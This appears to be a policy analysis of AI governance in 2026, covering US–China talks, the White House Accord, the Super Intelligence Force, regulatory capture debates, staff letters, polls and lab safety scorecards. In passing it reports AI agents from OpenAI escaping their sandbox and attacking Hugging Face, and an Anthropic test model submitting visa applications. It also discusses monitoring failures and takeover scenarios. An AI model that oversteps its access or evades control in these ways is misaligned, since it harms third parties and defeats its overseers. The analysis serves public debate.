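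At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must take part in any major military decision involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

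Trump then announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He had also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that the leaders would meet within days for the fourth time that year. It also reported slow progress on a military memorandum about preventing accidents, a much more familiar subject than AI.

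None of these steps limits training or opens a data centre to inspectors. Sharing test methods comes closest to the proposals, because it gives technical staff on both sides a reason to work together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The panel can give governments, including those with few experts of their own, a common set of facts, but it has no inspectors and no authority over chips.

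## The view that developers need no new obligations

Most of the proposals so far would put new duties on developers. The Trump administration thinks existing law is enough and new rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI. The venture capitalist David Sacks suspects the leading labs want rules in order to hold back smaller rivals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think harm depends mostly on how people use AI, so hospitals, banks and other defenders matter more than labs in preventing it. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

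### Existing law, the lead over China and self-policing

President Trump calls the fear of AI taking over a "hoax", but he wrote on 19 September 2026 that the government would look out for bad uses of AI "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trump says he will form new AI Force*. A few days earlier, Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that many agencies already have rules that apply to AI.

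There is a reasonable case for this view. Fraud and hacking are illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceptive practices, so it could already sue a lab that advertised a safeguard it didn't have. General laws can also cover harms that no legislator foresaw, whereas the FRONTIER Act depends on terms such as "loss of control" that nobody has yet defined.

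Trump also says regulation would hinder the United States in competing with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, gives a more careful version of this argument. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the country deal with them. He has a point if the main danger is a hostile state with better AI, but his argument is weaker if the main danger is a model that escapes its developer, because an American model could do as much damage as a Chinese one.

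The effect on the American lead also depends on the rule. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would use up a third to a half of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. A duty to report incidents would use up almost none of it. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against rules that slow training than against rules that require companies to inform officials.

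The administration's alternative is the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump calls "morally binding". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. These dates are much sooner than the FRONTIER Act's first licensed assessments would be, but the companies face no penalty for missing them.

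### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Clayton chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days for its work. Its report is therefore due by 12 February 2027.

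According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require labs to tell the government about breaches and hacks. So the task force may recommend a new obligation, even though the president sees no need for more regulation.

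Three vice-chairs run the committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing a system for labs to report incidents. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, handles critical infrastructure, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson handles law enforcement. The task force has also commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers, which Sacks will lead, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The study will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cyber and biological risks. Sacks said in 2025 that people were exaggerating concerns about superintelligence and job losses far beyond the evidence, so he should at least listen to sceptics.

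The White House has not announced any power for the task force to give a lab orders, inspect its records or stop a model. El Cronista reported in October that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord either. Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Since Ferguson runs the FTC, the task force's members can do more through their own agencies than as a group. Wiles can extend the 120 days or move the work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

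National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes how the Justice Department's own task force will coordinate AI prosecutions and civil cases, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open or settle AI cases, which will probably slow some investigations, according to the article.

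Existing law is enough only if the authorities find out about harm and the law covers it. The 2026 incidents cast doubt on both conditions. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, labs often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. The main federal hacking statute generally applies to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. Nobody seems to have meant OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors might struggle to bring a case. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence.

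The administration has sent mixed signals about enforcement. In October the task force's leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A month later, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more of them (Bloomberg, relayed by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). That may well produce more reports, but it is a problem for people who rely on existing law to deter carelessness, because a company that expects leniency has less to fear. A legal duty to report, with protection only for companies that report promptly, would keep more of the deterrent.

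Sacks thinks the market supplies much of the rest. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic face huge product liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. After the Hugging Face incident, he wrote, it was "simply good business" for them to trade some raw power for reliability. This fits Tsoy's finding that competition can reward companies for avoiding errors their customers notice. But customers can't punish a lab for an incident they haven't heard about, or boycott a model it uses only internally.

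### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected models to be held up in the same way while China moved ahead.

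In his September post, Sacks also challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they think their unreleased models are frightening. He argued that they can do so without asking anyone, because the two companies are the frontier. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a "cartel", or to send evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier. He also disputed METR's independence, citing what he described as its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic has since taken up part of the challenge by delaying the main training of its next model.

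The best economic argument for Sacks's view is about fixed costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that a large company can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Suppose an audit costs every developer $10m a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $20bn and 10% for a start-up that earns $100m. If the cost drives out a start-up that would have taken $200m in sales from the lab, and the lab keeps half of those sales as profit, the lab spends $10m to gain $100m, even if the audit makes nobody safer. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

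The same Townhall column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* cites the meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection because it helped them sell to Europe. They got taxpayers to pay for the inspectors, while their smaller competitors had to meet the same federal requirements. This example shows why big companies might want regulation, but it doesn't show that meat inspection was a bad idea, since a rule can both help incumbents and protect the public.

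Supporters of regulation can reply that the actual bills exempt small companies. The start-up with $100m in revenue is well below California's threshold for a framework. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't make it pay for an audit unless it had also spent at least $1bn on AI development in three years. In that case, $10m would be at most 1% of that spending.

This is a good reply to the simplest form of the charge, but it has several gaps:

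- **Challengers grow.** A company that wants to compete at the frontier will probably have to spend $1bn, and may cross the line while it still has little revenue. A $10m audit would take a fifth of its income if it earned just over $50m, the Act's revenue threshold.
- **Delay has no size threshold.** If every covered model had to wait for approval, a young company living on its investors' money could run out of cash in the queue.
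- **Some duties don't fit open models.** WLRN describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026 that would make developers of advanced AI maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. A company that has published a model's weights can't do this, however rich it is.
- **Somebody still has to write the standards.** Exempting small companies doesn't stop large ones from influencing officials and auditors.

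The last problem also affects the administration's approach. Clayton is working on common industry standards with the six companies that signed the Accord, which their smaller rivals did not sign. Anyone who fears a cartel has at least as much reason to worry about those meetings as about public rule-making, in which start-ups could comment and sue.

The higher a law sets its thresholds to exempt small developers and avoid regulatory capture, the more likely it is to miss a dangerous model that a small lab has trained efficiently.

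Sacks has his own interests, since venture capitalists make money when start-ups succeed, but neither side's motives show whether a particular rule would help. Even if a rule benefits Anthropic, it is unnecessary only if the danger is small or markets and courts already deal with it. The incidents of 2026 made that harder to believe. They involved the two companies Sacks calls a duopoly, so a law that covered only the largest labs would have covered the labs responsible. If the leading labs are pulling further ahead, as Sacks says they claim, they have less to gain from burdening the companies behind them, although cheap open models could still force down their prices.

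### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric power, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because doctors, regulators and insurers want evidence. On this view, society will have time to notice problems and respond to them.

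Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety depends on how a model is used, not just on the model. A persuasive email can be an advertisement or a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away passwords. The model writing it often lacks the information to distinguish the two. An email provider can see that thousands of strangers received it, and a bank can see that someone then tried to empty an account. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of the model, in places such as email services and banks.

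They also oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. It fails if one model leaks or one country refuses to take part, and it gives a few companies and governments a great deal of power. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The strongest reason to prefer resilience to restraints on American developers is that it also helps against models built elsewhere. Well-maintained software resists an attack whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model, and maintaining it doesn't require negotiating a treaty or finding hidden chips.

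But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does support some duties for developers, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had predicted a much faster and more dangerous takeoff. The two groups agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with supporters of the FRONTIER Act mainly about licences and the power to stop a model, and much less about telling the public what labs are doing.

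### What resilience asks of everyone else

Applied to four kinds of defenders, resilience would require something like this:

| Defender | What it would do | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Test AI tools on their own patients; keep offline backups and staff who can work without the tools | Small hospitals have few people who can run such tests |
| Banks | Confirm unusual payments by a second route; limit what an AI agent can transfer without approval | Customers dislike delays |
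| Software maintainers | Use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and release fixes quickly | Volunteers maintain much widely used software, and users install fixes late |
| Vaccine makers | Keep adaptable vaccine designs and spare factory capacity ready | Almost nobody buys the vaccine before an outbreak |

A hospital can't rely on a developer's tests alone. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in a hospital. A local trial could have revealed the problem, but limiting the power of AI models would not have fixed it. Banks already have supervisors who could require similar trials.

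Software maintainers may gain most from AI, because they can search their own code for flaws before publishing it. They also need to warn one another. A 2015 law protects American companies that share information about digital threats, but it is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA. Renewing it would be an easy way to improve resilience and would require nothing of AI developers. The Super Intelligence Force has also discussed letting infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

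Biology is the hardest case. In 2020, getting from the genome of the Covid-19 virus to the first authorised vaccine took about 11 months, and health organisations now aim for 100 days. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become about 1.6 million in 14 weeks, so even a vaccine that met the target would arrive late. Resilience would also need early detection, protective equipment and checks by the companies that make DNA to order.

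All this costs money, and most of it would come from people who didn't create the risk. Asking hospitals to prepare for a catastrophe doesn't give an AI lab any more reason to prevent one. Some hospitals would also spend too little on their own defences, so governments would probably have to subsidise or require the spending, which could easily mean many new obligations for everyone except developers.

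The case for relying on defenders assumes that harm comes through use and that the institutions deciding on that use are cautious. At Hugging Face, no hospital, bank or other cautious customer stood between the model and the harm. A lab can adopt a new model the day it exists, without waiting for a regulator or redesigning a factory, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gives little protection against accidents inside a lab.

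Narayanan and Kapoor could reply with an argument from their 2025 essay, that people can control AI systems with ordinary security methods, such as giving a system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, even if nobody has solved alignment. On this account, the sandbox and the monitoring failed in July, and better engineering could have prevented the attack. Hugging Face also announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents, which supports the emphasis on defenders. Society absorbed the damage, and nobody has reported any injuries.

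This reply is fairly convincing about the cause of the incident, but it implies that somebody should make sure labs use those security methods. When a lab runs agents on its own computers, it is both developer and user, so the principle that responsibility lies with the user makes the lab responsible.

Whether defenders can manage with so little help depends on how fast attacks improve. If models get better at finding flaws only gradually, maintainers using the same models can keep up. If Amodei is right that a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, hospitals that need a year to replace old software won't be ready. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies built and deployed AI in the near future that could do nearly everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. They doubted this would happen, and their advice to concentrate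 on defenders depends heavily on that forecast.

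## The view that pressure from staff and the public comes first

Every plan so far needs someone in charge to agree to it. A safety framework depends on a company's leaders, a law needs votes in Congress, and Plan A needs an unusually wise American president. Draft laws, a draft treaty and detailed advice for companies already exist, so some people think the missing ingredient is political will. They want to start with pressure from staff and the public, to make AI safety harder for leaders to ignore.

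A chief executive who could lose good researchers, or a politician who could lose an election, can respond to pressure without believing that AI might kill everyone. Pressure also helps leaders who already believe it, because a chief executive who wants to delay a model can tell investors that key staff would otherwise quit.

Texas shows that public pressure can quickly change a government's stated policy, but that it can take further pressure to change what the government does. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". After voters turned against data centres, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and that Texas shut down the automatic system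 responsible. Abbott lost the November election despite these changes.

### Letters and resignations

Labs compete for a small number of researchers, who also see problems before anyone outside does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking to anyone except the labs themselves. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, lists their four requests:

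- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns inside the company
- a culture that lets staff raise risks with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, describes why the first request mattered. In its exit agreements, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company, and it kept the agreements secret from current staff. It took steps to undo them only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected. Saunders had planned to leave quietly, but the agreements destroyed his remaining trust.

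California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier labs, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't. According to Crowell & Moring, Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a seat in Congress in November, wants federal whistleblower protection too.

By 2026 many more employees were willing to sign a public statement. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counts 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the list from that day, or 24% of the total, compared with 46% in 2024.

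Signing was also safer this time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. By the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So the letter is better evidence of what the labs were willing to ask the US government to do than of staff forcing their employers to change.

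Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to its opening remark that a better future is "not guaranteed", since experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but he thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. A blunter letter with fewer names might have been more informative to politicians, because employees risk little by signing something their boss has signed too.

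Staff give up more by resigning. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first and largest stage of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. By 9 September, his post about resigning had been viewed more than 115 million times. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

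But Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. Whistleblower protection would have done little for him, because he was making a prediction rather than reporting a violation. His resignation did prompt a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

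Amodei published his plan to slow frontier AI development within days, but he gave other reasons for it, so it isn't clear that Coxon influenced it.

### Investors and customers

Shareholders of a listed company can put a proposal to its annual meeting. Most of these votes are only advisory in the United States, but a large minority in favor can embarrass a board. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI. The proposal, which Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported, won more than a third of the votes but failed.

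This method is weaker against the companies that matter most for AI safety. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control more than half of their companies' shareholder votes. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could give outside investors influence, but how much depends on those shares' voting rights.

Investors can also punish a company for reasons other than carelessness about AI. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over a security scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to. Pressure from Congress may have been more useful. Before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips, a small step towards the tracking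 that an international agreement would need.

Customers can write safety conditions into a contract, but a powerful customer can also demand fewer limits. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a dispute over military AI in which Anthropic rejected terms from the US Department of War, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept them. The employees wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They meant the letter to show staff at both companies that they agreed with each other.

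### What the polls measure

Most American voters wanted to slow AI down long before the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up. A think tank that favours caution commissioned that survey, but later polls had similar results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

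People agree less on what to do. The voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want AI to slow down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. A politician who promises both will eventually have to choose between them, unless China slows down too or the American lead is large enough that the country can lose some of it and stay ahead.

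The polls also mix very different worries. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, is unusually helpful because it covered each worry separately.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
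| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

A third of the public worries about extinction, which is a lot of people for such an extreme danger, but about twice as many worry about jobs. Hacking is the most common worry, shared by majorities in both parties, so legislators could probably find support for rules aimed at incidents like the one at Hugging Face without first persuading anyone about extinction.

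Few voters put AI first. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Another survey before the election, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, found that about 4 in 10 voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while 8 in 10 said the same about the cost of living.

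### The midterms and the data-centre votes

AI looked like a more important political issue after the election on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. The question combined the two topics, so the 56% total doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. The poll also found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

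Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the results as bans and halts to construction, but many of the measures were narrower, such as a cap on facilities that use more than 25 megawatts or a 180-day pause. Citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures.

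Electricity bills seem to have mattered much more than superintelligence. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Capital B that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. The director of an Ohio poll gave similar reasons, along with a desire for local control, in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A lab could meet many of these demands by paying for its own power supply, or it could build in another state, and in either case it could still train whatever model it liked.

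The two kinds of concern do overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres. Some winning candidates also connected the two. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned against data centres and has proposed a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, elected to the House from the same state, opposed local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

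The polls and results suggest that few voters are likely to punish legislators for requiring AI safety tests or incident reports. They are much weaker evidence that voters would punish legislators for doing nothing. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask about safety rules separately from data centres, and ask what people would give up for those rules, such as cheaper services or part of the lead over China.

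### Campaigns and protest

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, tries to show public support by collecting signatures. More than 50,000 people signed its call to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Sanders and Casar have since introduced a bill in Congress with a similar aim, though that doesn't show that the petition led to it.

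Other groups go directly to legislators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefs politicians individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 members of the UK Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. A politician risks little by backing a campaign, so a better test of support is whether they would vote for a particular bill when their party opposes it.

Campaigners in Washington now have an obvious place to take their concerns. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and more than two dozen had joined by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues. Its members plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions so that they can advise Congress.

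Protest has been most successful against data centres. Groups in Memphis challenged pollution from an xAI facility, and in May 2026 demonstrators gathered at the Utah State Capitol to oppose a planned site. Axios reported in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) that by August candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from such projects. These protesters had a particular building to oppose and local officials with power over land use. Training runs are harder to protest against because people usually don't know when one will start, and town councils don't issue permits for them.

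### Staying, speaking out or leaving

Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but made opposite choices. People who stay at a lab can do safety research and influence decisions that outsiders never hear about. The first draft of OpenAI's safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a "Critical" risk. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk.

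Saunders later wrote that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in that discussion had left. If so, few of those who won the promise were still there to defend it. He still thinks leaving is the safest default for employees whose managers withhold information from them, exclude them from decisions and are accountable to no one. He worries that people inside a race can always find a reason to think their presence makes it better, so he wants companies to write down in advance what would make them stop racing. Employees could also write down what would make them resign, which would make it harder to excuse each new disappointment.

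Speaking out while staying at a company seems to combine the advantages of both, but an employee who does it can lose some influence. A researcher who says on a podcast that the whole industry should stop may lose permission to give interviews, and managers may start to see safety staff as troublemakers. An internal memo might do more to change a particular decision. But people who hear alignment researchers talk only about promising results may conclude that the labs have things under control. Companies also point to safety research when they argue that they should be allowed to continue. If a company punished someone for calling the race reckless, the public would learn something important about the company.

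Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that a senior researcher at Anthropic can speak very frankly in public. It is less clear that a junior employee could, or that anyone could at a lab whose leaders think the danger is small.

Whether concerned employees should resign probably depends on their job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost no safety research when he left. If one of Shlegeris's ten concerned employees resigned, the company would lose a tenth of that team, and its leaders might not mind. A mass resignation by safety staff would attract far more attention. But the company could describe its remaining work on getting models to follow instructions as alignment research, and many politicians wouldn't know the difference.

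### Whether incidents create political will

Some people expect leaders to act only after something goes wrong. The sponsors of three state AI laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026). Companies, Congress and the White House took steps in the months after the July disclosures.

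| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed slowing AI with White House officials |
| Mid-September | Anthropic and then OpenAI promise access for embedded evaluators |
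| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| November | House members form the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a compulsory wait before developers use new models |

The order of events doesn't prove that the incidents caused the responses, because some of the responses had already begun. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June. The administration had been restricting new models for two months before the employees' letter, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The letter cites the automation of AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. An approaching election also gave politicians a reason to talk about AI, whatever the labs had done.

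The content of each response is a better clue than its date to whether incidents prompted it. The new caucus plans to investigate malfunctions, and the Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for reporting incidents. Both would have been less likely if there had been no incidents. The dispute over pre-empting state laws would probably be much the same if OpenAI's agents had never escaped.

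People's own explanations are also some evidence. Amodei cites the attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. Mowshowitz writes that before the attack he would have called a forced slowdown premature, but that OpenAI in particular may now need to stop and fix its models. Both men already took the danger seriously, whereas Trump still calls the fear of AI taking over a hoax, so the same events seem to have moved people by very different amounts.

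Incidents may most help proposals that are ready beforehand. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure because they had already written most of it. More than four months later, neither chamber had passed it.

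## Do companies keep safety promises, and can one slow down alone?

No federal law is in force, so the main limits on American frontier developers are a few state laws and the developers' own promises. Trusting developers to lead makes sense only if companies keep their promises when doing so is expensive, and if a company that slows down reduces the danger even if its rivals carry on.

### What the scorecards measure

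*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies' public records with the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60%.

A low score could mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted and told nobody. The commitments were often too vague to tell what would satisfy them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them or inform the public. The White House Accord of 2026 improves on this by including an outside auditor but, as Gan points out, it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

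*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 12 companies' published frameworks commit them to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The remaining 46% of the marks are for commitments that none of the companies makes in full.

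METR's survey of the same kind of documents looks more favourable because METR recorded whether a framework covers a subject, while Stelling and colleagues judged how much it promises. All 12 frameworks METR studied had provisions on accountability, and eight described when the company would halt development. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for risk governance was 20%. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause, and that it isn't clear who has the final say.

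Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company has never stated its limit, it can relax that limit without outsiders noticing. Several companies also measure their risk relative to their competitors'. If each may release a model that adds only a little to the danger its rivals already pose, every release raises the level of danger the next company can treat as normal.

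These scores describe documents, but a company could ignore an excellent framework or take precautions it never wrote down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover conduct as well. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from five of the companies. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which includes a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI.

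The index partly reflects the institute's own aims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts also used evidence only up to 3 June 2026. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Five weeks later its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the high ranking was a poor guide to what was about to happen. The reviewers had noticed a relevant weakness, though, as the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely.

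### Promises that companies have loosened

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

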